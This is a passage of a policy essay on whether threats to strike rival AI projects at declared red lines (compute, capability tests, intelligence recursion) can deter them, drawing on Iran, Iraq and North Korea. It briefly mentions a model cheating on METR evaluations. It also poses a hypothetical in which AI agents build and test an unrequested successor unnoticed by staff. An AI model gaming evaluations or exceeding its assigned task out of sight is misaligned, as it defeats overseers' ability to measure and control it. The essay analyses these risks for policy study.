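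Wildeford and Delaney point out that people now regard training an AI system as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable. For the threat to work, they argue, governments would have to start to see frontier training runs or large data centers as something like acts of war. A declaration by one country that kept training its own models would not change attitudes in this way, but a treaty might, because the countries enforcing the limit would already have closed their own large clusters or put them under inspection.

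### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

Governments already use training compute as a regulatory threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Such thresholds are exact, and developers can estimate before training whether they will exceed them. These rules determine who has to file reports and run tests, so if a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer only has to do some unnecessary paperwork. A threat to bomb needs a threshold that corresponds more closely to the danger.

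Training compute is only loosely connected to capability. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model that OpenAI had released about six months before it. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, and it could do this with a smaller model. A government that had set its limit just above GPT-4.5's compute to catch the next model would have missed GPT-5. Epoch expected OpenAI's next generation to use more compute again, so compute may still be a fair guide to capability over several years, but it's a poor guide to whether a particular training run is dangerous.

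Developers also learn to get more from the same amount of compute. In 2024 Epoch estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a training run at a fixed compute limit would achieve after two years what would have taken eight times as much compute at the start. The threatener could lower the limit to keep up, but it would then be threatening war over runs it had called acceptable the year before.

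MIRI's draft closes this gap in the compute red line by also banning research that leads toward superintelligence, but that ban is much harder to verify. A satellite can photograph a data center, but not three people developing a better training method with a whiteboard and some time on a small cluster.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A state making the threat could draw the line at what a model can do, rather than at proxies such as compute. The appendix to the MAIM proposal lists critical capabilities, such as expert-level virology, that could serve as red lines. Setting the line at a score on a standard test would seem to make it exact.

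Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, give some idea of how exact a capability threshold would be. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. In June 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. If time horizons double every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest figures amounts to about 18 months of progress. If a government had drawn its red line at 40 hours, both sides could have cited METR in a dispute over whether GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed it.

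METR had at least been able to run the model. A foreign government would have to rely on the developer's own results or on what its spies could steal. A developer that knew a high score might lead to an attack would have good reason to avoid rigorous or frequent testing.

MIRI gives further reasons to doubt that capabilities can serve as a line. Different capabilities advance together, so a developer trying to build a better programming assistant will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers can't predict how good their next model will be at, for instance, finding weaknesses in software. A model's abilities can also grow considerably after its main training, when people train it further or connect it to better tools. A model could therefore pass an honest test and cross the line months later, without another main training run for anyone to notice.

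Tests are more useful where the developer cooperates, and much less so as the basis of a threat against a rival that doesn't.

### Intelligence recursion

The proposal draws its line at fully autonomous AI research, the latest of the four lines. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think losing control would then be highly likely. A state that did keep control might gain a lead that others could never close.

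If they are right, this is the line most clearly worth a war. It is also the least arbitrary of the four in principle, since research done without people differs in kind from research done with them. A MAIM co-author defended it in a reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article. He argued that a rival is endangered by the gap between the two countries' capabilities, and that during a recursion a lead of a few months could turn into a very large gap. An attempt at recursion is therefore a bid for dominance in a way that other AI development may not be. He also expected governments to refine their lines over time, through official talks and unofficial ones between experts. The MAIM paper itself, however, lists defining escalation thresholds among its "wicked" problems, meaning open-ended problems with no fixed solution.

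MIRI objects that this line is as late as a line could be. A permitted activity, such as AI systems writing software on their own, is only a short step from a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. Some people also think a recursion might take much less time than the months Hendrycks expects, too little for anyone to identify and respond to it.

It may also be hard to say when a recursion has begun. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. Yet its system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Measured by the share of work that AI systems lead, Anthropic had gone a quarter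 of the way toward automation, but nobody could yet point to the change in speed that makes a recursion dangerous and that Hendrycks and his coauthors fear.

A red line has to use one of these measures, and rivals could get around either. If the line forbids fully autonomous research, a laboratory can stay within it by employing a few people to approve each experiment with a click. If the line refers to speed, the threatener has to wait until progress has already accelerated and then show that AI systems were the reason.

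### Salami tactics

The classic way around a red line is salami tactics, in which a challenger advances in steps that are each too small to justify the threatened response. Schelling illustrated this with a child whose parents have told him not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and before long he is swimming.

Anthropic's figures show how AI could approach a red line in small steps. From February to August 2026, the share of research that Claude led grew by about four percentage points a month. If a rival government had threatened to strike when AI systems took over AI research, it would have had to choose a month to act, with no obvious difference between 26 and 30 percent, or between 70 and 74 percent.

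In the model from the previous section, suppose a project will eventually do 100 units of harm in ten equal steps. A strike still removes half of the harm (p = 0.5) and costs 70, and backing down still costs 25. If the threatener judges each step separately, a strike prevents 5 units of harm and avoids a loss of 25, so it gains 30 for a cost of 70 and the threatener never strikes. If the threatener weighs the whole project from the start, a strike gains 50 + 25 = 75, so it strikes. But it must be nearly certain that the rival will complete every step. If there is an 80 percent chance that the rival will do so and a 20 percent chance that it will stop at once, a strike gains only 40 + 25 = 65, and the threatener waits for more evidence. By then, the rival may have copied its model weights to other places, which lowers p.

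Altman's data on territory give some reason not to make too much of this, since they contain only a handful of cases since 1918 in which one country repeatedly sliced land from another in peacetime. A neighbor who loses one piece of land tends to prepare for the next attempt. Taking land, however, requires a decision each time. MIRI notes that the help AI systems give to AI researchers will increase smoothly as models improve, so each small advance comes as a by-product of ordinary commercial work. The developer may have no plan to evade anything, and the threatener never gets a new provocation to react to.

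### Early lines and late lines

Violations of a red line on chips are easy to detect, but the line also forbids many harmless activities. A line on recursive self-improvement is closer to the real danger, but outsiders can hardly detect a violation and would have little time to respond. The two conditions from the previous section show how each kind of line fails.

If the threat is to bomb any unregistered large cluster, the threatener would almost certainly notice the building, so d is close to 1. A strike might prevent 90 percent of the harm the cluster would do, since nobody has yet trained anything on it. But one cluster may account for only 10 of the 100 units of harm the threatener fears from the rival's AI program. Bombing it would prevent 9 units of harm and avoid the 25 the threatener would lose by backing down. That total of 34 is less than the 70 it would lose by striking, so the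 rival can build the cluster in full view. The threat would be believable only if the threatener attributed at least half of all the harm it fears to that one cluster.

For a threat to strike at the start of a recursion, V is the full 100. With p at 0.5, the threat is just believable, because a strike would gain the threatener 75 and lose it 70. But suppose the threatener has only a 30 percent chance of noticing in time and, as before, the rival stands to gain 100 and gives up 10 to make the attempt. A strike would then have to do over 250 units of added damage to deter the rival, even if the rival were certain that detection meant an attack. The threat also stops being believable if copied weights reduce p to 0.4, because a strike then gains the threatener only 65.

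MIRI accepts the main drawback of early lines, which is that people would wait longer for some benefits of advanced AI. In the model, this makes G larger, because the rival gives up medical research and business software along with the dangerous systems, so deterring it takes a stronger threat. The best argument for the recursion line is that it leaves most of these benefits available.

A government could draw several red lines and reserve bombing for the last. MIRI's draft treaty partly follows this approach, since its enforcement begins with economic measures. A rival has more reason to expect milder penalties for a small breach, because imposing them does less harm to the threatener. These penalties may be most useful for revealing a country's plans. If it accepts sanctions rather than register a data center, its rivals may assign V a higher value when they consider a strike.

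### Iran's uranium

Governments have already set numerical red lines for Iran's nuclear program, under better conditions than any AI project is likely to offer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measured Iran's enriched uranium and published the amounts every few months. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from under 1 percent in natural uranium to about 4 percent for most power reactors and about 90 percent for weapons. A country that has reached 20 percent has already done about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 percent.

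In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. He said Iran must not accumulate enough uranium enriched to 20 percent to make one weapon after further enrichment, which analysts took to mean about 240 kilograms. President Barack Obama drew his line at Iran getting a nuclear weapon. Hymans and Gratias trace the disagreement to an assumption on Netanyahu's side that having enough highly enriched uranium is practically the same as having a bomb. People who want to limit AI chips make a similar assumption about large clusters and superintelligence.

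Two weeks after the speech, Singh (2012), in *Defining Our Red Lines*, cited an estimate that Iran could have enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in as little as two to four months. He defended red lines as an aid to diplomacy but argued that a single line would not block all of Iran's routes to a weapon.

Iran stayed under Netanyahu's limit. It held about 91 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent in August 2012 and about 196 in November 2013. It had produced over 400 kilograms by then, but had converted the rest into a form suited to reactor fuel, which would take extra time to turn back. Meanwhile, it went from roughly 11,500 installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to about 19,000, so it could have made the material it still lacked faster than before. The limit seems to have influenced how much Iran kept in stock, although sanctions and the prospect of negotiations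 may also have contributed. It didn't stop Iran from getting closer to a bomb by adding centrifuges. An AI developer could similarly keep every training run under 10²⁴ operations while its researchers found ways to get more capability out of each one.

A 2015 agreement set tighter limits, and the United States left it in 2018. Brewer and Nephew write in *The new red line on Iran will fail* that the first Trump administration then began to treat any cut in Iran's breakout time as unacceptable. Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb. It was about a year under the agreement and fell to weeks within a few years. Joe Biden returned to a promise about the weapon itself. In *A Redline for Iran?*, Brewer and Miller quote him as saying that Iran would "never get a nuclear weapon on my watch", and his envoy Robert Malley as warning against advances that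 came "too close for comfort". This replaced a limit stated in months with one that nobody could measure.

Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021. By the summer of 2022 it also held over 300 kilograms at 20 percent, well past the limit Netanyahu had set ten years before, and nobody bombed its enrichment plants. In May 2024 the IAEA put the stock of 60 percent uranium at 142.1 kilograms. Noronha (2024) used this figure in *Blocking the Breakout* to argue that Washington should declare and enforce a red line. About 42 kilograms of uranium at that level is enough for one weapon if enriched further. By June 2025 Iran had around 440 kilograms, enough for ten.

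*Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran*, an essay in The American Interest, argues that governments lose credibility when they keep shifting their red lines. The record before June 2025 fits that argument, but if Iran's government had concluded from the abandoned lines that nobody would ever strike, it would have been wrong. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program on June 13, 2025, and the United States bombed three of the program's main sites nine days later. Both countries attacked Iran again in 2026.

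No declared number explains the date of the first attack. Iran had not tested a weapon, and American intelligence agencies had said in March 2025 that they did not believe it was building one. Israel cited the size of Iran's stockpile and what it described as recent work on a weapon. American negotiators had demanded in May that Iran give up enrichment altogether, but Iran had been enriching uranium since 2006. The biggest change in the previous year was that striking had become less dangerous for Israel, which lowered C in the strike condition after V had been rising for years. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran counted on to retaliate, and had destroyed much of Iran's air defense.

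Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, criticized the early policy toward Iran for focusing too much on where to set the line. He argued that governments prefer tangible indicators and neglect the goals that give those indicators their meaning. Japan has tons of separated plutonium, enough for many weapons, and no one threatens to bomb it. A red line on chips also leaves out the owner's goals. The same cluster could belong to a state that wants to dominate its rivals or to a company that sells translation software. If the government making the threat can't tell which, it will doubt whether a strike is worth the consequences.

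Even after six decades of nuclear inspections, Levite and Dalton find no clear agreement on how to define or measure the point just short of a nuclear weapon in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, placed Iran at that point because it had enriched uranium to 60 percent. Wildeford and Delaney suggest in a footnote that for countries outside the official nuclear powers, building a nuclear weapon is itself a fairly clear and visible line. A finished or tested weapon may be a clear line, but Iran spent over a decade approaching it while governments disagreed about how close it was.

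The strikes also made Iran's program harder to monitor. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and inspectors could no longer verify where the 440 kilograms of enriched uranium were. Anyone who set a new red line for that stockpile would have had no published figure to compare with it. An AI company whose data centers had been bombed would likewise have little reason to keep publishing the share of its research that its models lead.

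## Slow and uncertain detection

When Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA, foreign governments lost their best source of information about its uranium. A government that wanted to police a rival's AI laboratories would have no inspectors to begin with. In the restraint condition, d is the chance that it notices that the rival has crossed a red line before the rival gains something a strike can't take away. That might be a finished model whose weights the rival has copied to a dozen sites, or a cyberweapon the model has already written.

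### A ten-week response

Suppose the threatener needs six weeks to detect a crossing, three to assess the evidence and decide, and one to prepare the strike, for a total of ten weeks. If the line is set eight weeks before the irreversible gain, the strike comes two weeks too late to prevent it, however determined the threatener is. Setting the line thirty weeks before the gain would leave twenty weeks to spare.

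In practice, detection might take more or less than six weeks. Suppose the chance of discovery is one in six each week, so that discovery takes six weeks on average, and the rest of the response takes four. If the line is eight weeks from the gain, the threatener has four weeks to discover the crossing, and its chance of doing so is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52 percent. If the line is thirty weeks away, it has 26 weeks, and the chance is 99 percent. In the earlier example, where the rival stood to gain 100 and was certain that detection meant a strike, deterring it would require about 124 of added damage with the nearer line and about 41 with the farther one.

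A government may need more than three weeks to make the decision. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, from the US Army War College, describes military officers who disagreed strongly about what would count as a clear signal of impending war. Agreement may be even harder to reach about an intelligence recursion, because officers have studied how wars begin but nobody has seen a country begin a recursion. A government could save time by agreeing on a standard of proof beforehand, and it might start with the scenario exercise that CNAS recommends.

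An escalation ladder also takes time. If the threatener first tries a cyberattack and waits three weeks to see whether the project has stopped, the ten weeks become thirteen. The MAIM proposal recommends a ladder to lower the risk of war, but escalating slowly requires setting the red line further from the danger.

### What outsiders can observe

Construction gives the longest warning. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that large data centers are hard to hide because they need massive chillers to cool their equipment. It says Colossus 2, a very large site that Elon Musk's xAI was building, was scheduled to take 12 months, which is fast for the industry. Even at that pace, a government that spotted the foundations would have several times the ten weeks it needed.

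Satellite images can show data halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling towers, but not the chips inside. A series of images shows how fast a site is growing. In two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that the images did not always match what the companies had announced. The method works best for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, since smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities.

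Power use is another clue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, which analysts might notice on a power grid. But the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a determined state might be able to power such a site off the grid.

Chip purchases can be traced, but not completely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. It had matched only 15 percent of all the chips to particular sites, though it had looked only for large sites. A government with spies and customs records should do better.

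Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. As developers need less computing power to reach a given capability, they can use smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect searches for hidden sites to fail before efforts to track new chips or monitor known data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters.

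A state could also try to hide a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a hidden undersea installation could train a model on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. Outsiders would struggle to find it once it was built, though maintenance might give it away. An abandoned mine would be easier to maintain. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* calls data centers "costly to conceal". That cost is part of K, so a rival has less reason to hide a site even if the attempt would succeed.

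Epoch AI warns in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it, because AI companies rent computing power under deals that are sometimes secret. A new algorithm does not require a new building, and a company can put its best model to work on AI research using the same machines that served customers the day before, so watching data centers may not reveal either change.

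### Arnold's objection

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that these limits could defeat MAIM. States would mainly watch compute, chips and data centers, but progress could depend just as much on new algorithms, new architectures and more efficient use of data. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built at a much lower cost than comparable American models and released in January 2025. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

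About a month earlier, DeepSeek had published the model underlying R1, along with an estimate of its training cost. The surprise at R1 may therefore have come from inattention as much as from secrecy. A company trying to avoid a strike would publish neither the model nor the cost, so outsiders might not discover its project until a much later stage.

Arnold also worries about speed and the number of places to watch. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites. Governments would need spies to see inside, but a spy who can report on a laboratory's progress can probably also steal its methods. The target can't tell whether a spy is there to monitor it or to steal from it, so it may treat monitoring as an attempt to win the race. It also has good reason to spread false information that makes its program look less advanced.

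Arnold thinks China can currently monitor American AI projects more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones, because security at American laboratories is lax, while Chinese firms are harder to infiltrate and have close ties to their government. Many of those firms publish their models, though, which gives Washington some information. If Arnold is right, China may have a higher d than the United States. But in the quantitative model of strikes on computing power, a Chinese first strike was almost infeasible, so China may be less able than the United States to bomb its rival's projects, even if it can monitor them better.

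### Weeks or years

The sharpest disagreement about timing concerns intelligence recursion. MIRI warns that a recursion might happen too fast for any response, and Hendrycks and Khoja take this to mean days or weeks. They answer that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it. Arnold cites an even faster possibility, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff" of minutes, hours or days.

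These are all forecasts of something that has never happened. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, imagining a decade's worth of research in "a year, or a month". Under the ten-week budget, a strike could still prevent most of a year of this research, but a month of it would be over before the threatener had detected anything. Even a forecast of "months to years" doesn't guarantee enough time, because two months is less than ten weeks. The irreversible gain may also come well before superintelligence, for instance when the rival's AI can protect its data centers against cyberattack.

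As a fallback, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if recursion proves too close to superintelligence, states could use MAIM's recommended inspections to enforce earlier lines with wider safety margins. That would give states enough time to detect a violation and respond, provided the inspections exist by then.

### When the developer doesn't know

The target of an attack may be slow to find out what is happening in its own buildings, though discussions of detection often assume that it knows. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes how the Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant malfunction for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or domestic sabotage. European security researchers eventually discovered the worm.

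Stuxnet was an outside attack, but AI systems might surprise their owners without one. Suppose a laboratory sets several hundred AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to improve its training software, and they go on to design and test a successor that nobody asked for. If the staff don't read the records until two weeks later, the laboratory will have crossed a line on automated research without knowing it, and a foreign intelligence service would probably take longer to find out. A laboratory that deliberately hands its research over to AI systems will know when it did so. But a threat can't make a company stop at a line it doesn't know it has reached, and even a sincere denial from its government would be weak evidence that the line hasn't been crossed.

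### What an alarm is worth

An intelligence service can also report a crossing that never happened. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the rival has crossed the line, and the threatener's service raises an alarm in 80 percent of cases with a crossing and 10 percent of cases without one. In 1,000 such cases, 50 involve a crossing, and 40 of those set off an alarm. The 950 cases without a crossing set off another 95 alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 percent, are correct.

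The strike condition has to include this doubt. If q is the chance that the alarm is real, the threatener strikes when

qpV + A ≥ C.

With the usual figures (V = 100, p = 0.5, A = 25 and C = 70), a threatener that is certain of a violation strikes, because 50 + 25 = 75 exceeds 70. If q is 0.3, the total is only 15 + 25 = 40, so it waits. It strikes only if q is at least 0.9. To be that sure after one alarm, its intelligence service would have to cut false alarms from 10 percent of innocent cases to less than half a percent. This calculation still favors the threat's credibility, since it assumes that the penalty for ignoring an alarm is the full 25 even if hardly anyone outside the government knows about the alarm.

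If a second, independent source with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, the chance of a real crossing rises to 77 percent, and a third raises it to 96 percent. But a government that insists on three alarms would miss 49 percent of real crossings, and waiting for them also uses up the ten weeks. Sources are often less independent than they look, because two agencies may have heard the same story from the same person.

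### Complying and being bombed anyway

False alarms also affect the rival's decision. Baliga and colleagues built a model of deterrence for cyberattacks, where the victim often can't tell who attacked, or whether anyone did. Several potential attackers face one defender, who sees an unreliable signal and decides whom to punish. The model also fits AI if crossing a red line counts as the attack and a strike as the punishment. It assumes that the defender is willing to punish an attacker it can identify, which separates the effects of poor information from unwillingness to act.

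In the model, an attacker compares its gain with how much attacking *raises* its chance of punishment. If a state might be punished anyway, it has less to lose by attacking. In the terms used here, let f be the chance of a false alarm when the rival complies. Holding back is then no longer worth zero, because a rival that complies still risks the damage L with probability fs. It holds back only if

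dspG + (d − f)sL + K > G.

If G = 100, K = 10, p = 0.5, d = 0.8 and the threatener strikes after every alarm, added damage above 62.5 deters the rival when there are no false alarms. The damage must exceed about 71 if the false-alarm rate f is 0.1, and 125 if f is 0.4. If false alarms were as common as real ones (f = d), no amount of added damage would deter the rival, because it would suffer that damage just as often if it complied. States have little reason to trust an assurance that compliance will keep them safe if the threatener can't tell who has complied.

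Baliga and colleagues show that reducing false alarms always improves deterrence in their model. Fewer false alarms widen the gap between d and f, and make the defender more confident in each alarm and so more willing to act on it.

Other improvements can backfire. In one of their examples, the United States retaliates against some attacks that seem to come from North Korean servers. It then discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but it can't always detect that code. When it doesn't find the code, an attack now looks less like North Korea's work, so it retaliates less often, and the chance that North Korea attacks rises from a quarter to a third. A government that learned to recognize one unmistakable sign of a recursion, such as a certain kind of internal memo, might similarly hesitate whenever its spies failed to find that sign.

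The defender may also blame the wrong party. In 1998 the Pentagon traced intrusions into its computers to Abu Dhabi, suspected Iraq and sent a strike team. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. A large building is easier to trace than a hacker, but its owner and its user may be different companies from different countries. In the model, if one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects the others less, so they attack more often too. If several laboratories rented space in the same Gulf data centers, the one with the worst reputation would draw suspicion away from the others.

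### Is the race to blame?

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could drive states to attack too early. They reply to Arnold that this danger comes from the race to build superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A government that feared subjugation and couldn't see what its rival was doing would consider sabotage anyway. In their view, MAIM's talks, escalation ladders and inspections make that situation less volatile.

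Research on arms programs supports part of this reply. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models a state that can secretly invest in becoming stronger and an opponent that can attack first. If the investment is perfectly transparent, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If the investment may go undetected, the state is tempted to present its new strength as a fait accompli. The opponent knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, even if it has declared no red line. The political scientist David Lake, discussing the article on the blog The Duck of Minerva, stressed that the investment takes time to change the military balance, which gives the opponent a window in which to attack. A short window is also the problem in the ten-week budget.

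The reply is a good defense against the charge that MAIM creates the danger. It doesn't show that MAIM's threat would be believed, because a low d weakens the threat no matter who is to blame for d being low. Threats may lower d further, because a laboratory that expects bombs has more reason to hide its best results, scatter its computers and lie about its progress than one that expects only competition.

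### Needing inspections to win inspections

The MAIM proposal relies on the threat of sabotage to get a rival to accept inspections, which MIRI calls circular. Without inspections, the threatener can't tell whether the rival has crossed the line, so the rival has little reason to fear the threat and therefore little reason to admit inspectors.

MIRI sees two ways around this. A state could threaten to strike targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centers or assets unrelated to AI, unless the rival opens its laboratories. MIRI considers this unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. It also warns that a state that won access this way would have to examine it very carefully before trusting it. MIRI prefers drawing the line earlier, at chips, which outsiders can monitor without permission. That avoids the circularity but brings back the problem that a single cluster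 may not be worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can begin with each country's own spies and cyberweapons, and that the danger of misjudgment would then persuade both sides to accept verification. The formulas show when this could work. Suppose a rival that isn't crossing the line faces a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, a strike would follow, and the strike would do 100 units of damage. The rival's expected loss is 10, so it should admit inspectors if the secrets it would lose to them are worth less than that. An innocent state can thus want inspections even if the threatener is bad at catching guilty ones. But this holds only if an alarm is likely to lead to a strike. Between superpowers, striking on a 30 percent alarm gave the threatener a benefit of only 40 against a harm of 70. A rival that knows the threatener would ignore such an alarm has no reason to admit inspectors.

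A refusal to admit inspectors might itself be informative. If guilty states always refuse inspection and innocent ones refuse one time in five, a refusal after an alarm raises the chance of a real crossing from 30 percent to about 68 percent, still short of the 90 percent needed. The increase would be smaller if innocent states refused more often for reasons of their own.

Inspections can also come about without a threat of attack. American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites in 1988 under a treaty that both governments wanted, because it eliminated missiles on the other side that worried them. Two countries that both feared losing control of a recursion might agree to inspections too.

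### Iraq in 2003

UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before an American and British bombing campaign, and Saddam Hussein kept them out for almost four years. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies reported with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. The threat of invasion persuaded Saddam to let the inspectors return that November, but Iraq was far weaker than the United States and had good reason to expect an attack.

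The inspectors in Iraq didn't find the weapons. On March 7, 2003, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

Several things had made the alarm convincing. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors had discovered that Iraq was much closer to a bomb than Western agencies had believed, and analysts didn't want to miss a weapons program again. Much of the evidence about biological weapons came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. Saddam also obstructed inspectors, which seemed to confirm the suspicions, but he had other reasons to do so, including the fear that they would reveal the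 location of his forces to his enemies. An AI company with valuable trade secrets would have a similar reason to keep foreigners out of a data center that crossed no red line.

In *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the invasion. They argue that a state that can't rule out a secret program in another country may rationally attack even if no program exists. Lake's earlier work on the war put more weight on errors of judgment by leaders on both sides. The inspectors' reports somewhat support Lake's view, because better information was arriving and Washington made little use of it. But the Bush administration also had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone, so the war is an imperfect test of either explanation.

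The strike condition suggests why a weak alarm could be enough. If the United States expected to lose only 30 from the war, the earlier 30 percent alarm would have justified it, because the other side of the condition came to 15 + 25 = 40. The actual losses were far larger than the war's planners expected. For AI, this means a mistaken strike is most likely against a small state that hosts a suspicious cluster and can't hit back, and much less likely against China or the United States.

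In April 2003, North Korea's foreign ministry said the Iraq War had shown that disarming through inspections leads to war instead of preventing it. The statement was self-serving, since North Korea had already expelled its inspectors, but it is the reasoning one would expect from a state that had just watched Iraq comply and get invaded.

### North Korea, 2002–2006

In October 2002 American diplomats accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The dispute ended an agreement under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium program. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then restarted its reactor at Yongbyon and began extracting plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods. President George W. Bush said in May 2003 that the United States would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North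 Korea. That October North Korea announced that it had finished processing the rods, which held enough plutonium for several bombs. No country had attacked North Korea by the time it tested a bomb on October 9, 2006.

Slow detection doesn't explain this. North Korea announced most of the steps itself, and the inspectors' departure was an obvious warning. By its own account, it took about six months after that to extract the plutonium, more than twice the ten weeks in the example.

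The greater obstacle was the harm that could follow a strike. Seoul, a city of some ten million people, lies within range of North Korean artillery, and the United States was already fighting in Iraq. If that harm, C, is above 75, the usual figures rule out a strike even when the threatener is certain that the red line was crossed. Waiting also made a strike less useful. American planners knew where to aim while the fuel rods were in their storage pond, but once the plutonium was separated, it could be anywhere, like a copied set of model weights.

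The uranium program that started the dispute was much harder to see. American agencies were confident of it in 2002 and less confident by 2007. In November 2010 North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges inside the Yongbyon complex, which American satellites had been photographing since the 1980s.

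## Audience costs: does a public threat bind the leader who makes it?

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers for making a public threat and not carrying it out. President Bush seems to have suffered very little over North Korea. He said in 2003 that he would not tolerate a North Korean bomb, and his opponents at home could quote him once North Korea had tested one. His party lost both houses of Congress a month after the test, but the voters who turned against the Republicans were mostly thinking about Iraq and a run of corruption scandals.

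Audience costs are the main part of A in the strike condition, pV + A ≥ C. The usual example sets A at 25, and its threat becomes empty if A falls below 20. So it matters whether leaders really incur these costs when they back down, and whether they would incur them over AI.

### Fearon's argument

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modeled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. He assumed that domestic audiences punish a leader who escalates in public and then backs down, and that the punishment grows as the confrontation goes on. Both leaders know this before either makes a threat, so a leader who doesn't mean to fight has a reason to keep quiet, and a rival who hears a public threat can infer that the leader is more likely to mean it.

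The strike condition shows how this works for three leaders who face the same cost of striking (C = 70), the same chance of success (p = 0.5) and the same cost of backing down after a threat (A = 25), but expect different amounts of harm from a rival's AI project.

| Leader | Expected harm (V) | Loss if the rival crosses the line and the leader made no threat | Loss if the rival crosses the line after a public threat | Extra loss from having threatened |
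|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 160 | 150 (strikes) | 150 (strikes) | 0 |
| Wavering | 100 | 100 (does nothing) | 120 (strikes) | 20 |
| Bluffing | 40 | 40 (does nothing) | 65 (backs down) | 25 |

The resolved leader would strike anyway, so he risks nothing by threatening. The bluffing leader saves 40 if the rival gives way and loses 25 if it doesn't, so the bluff is worthwhile only if the rival has at least a 38 percent chance of giving way. If A were zero, all three could threaten without penalty and the rival would learn nothing from the threats. The wavering leader would not have struck before making the threat but does so afterwards, because backing down has become the worse option. Theorists call this tying one's hands. If both sides do it, neither can retreat and they go to war.

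Fearon concluded from the model that once a crisis has begun, each side's visible strength and interests no longer directly affect who backs down, because both governments took them into account when they entered it. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, which should give democracies an advantage over dictatorships. His conclusion is nearly the opposite of Press's view that leaders in a crisis look at power and interests.

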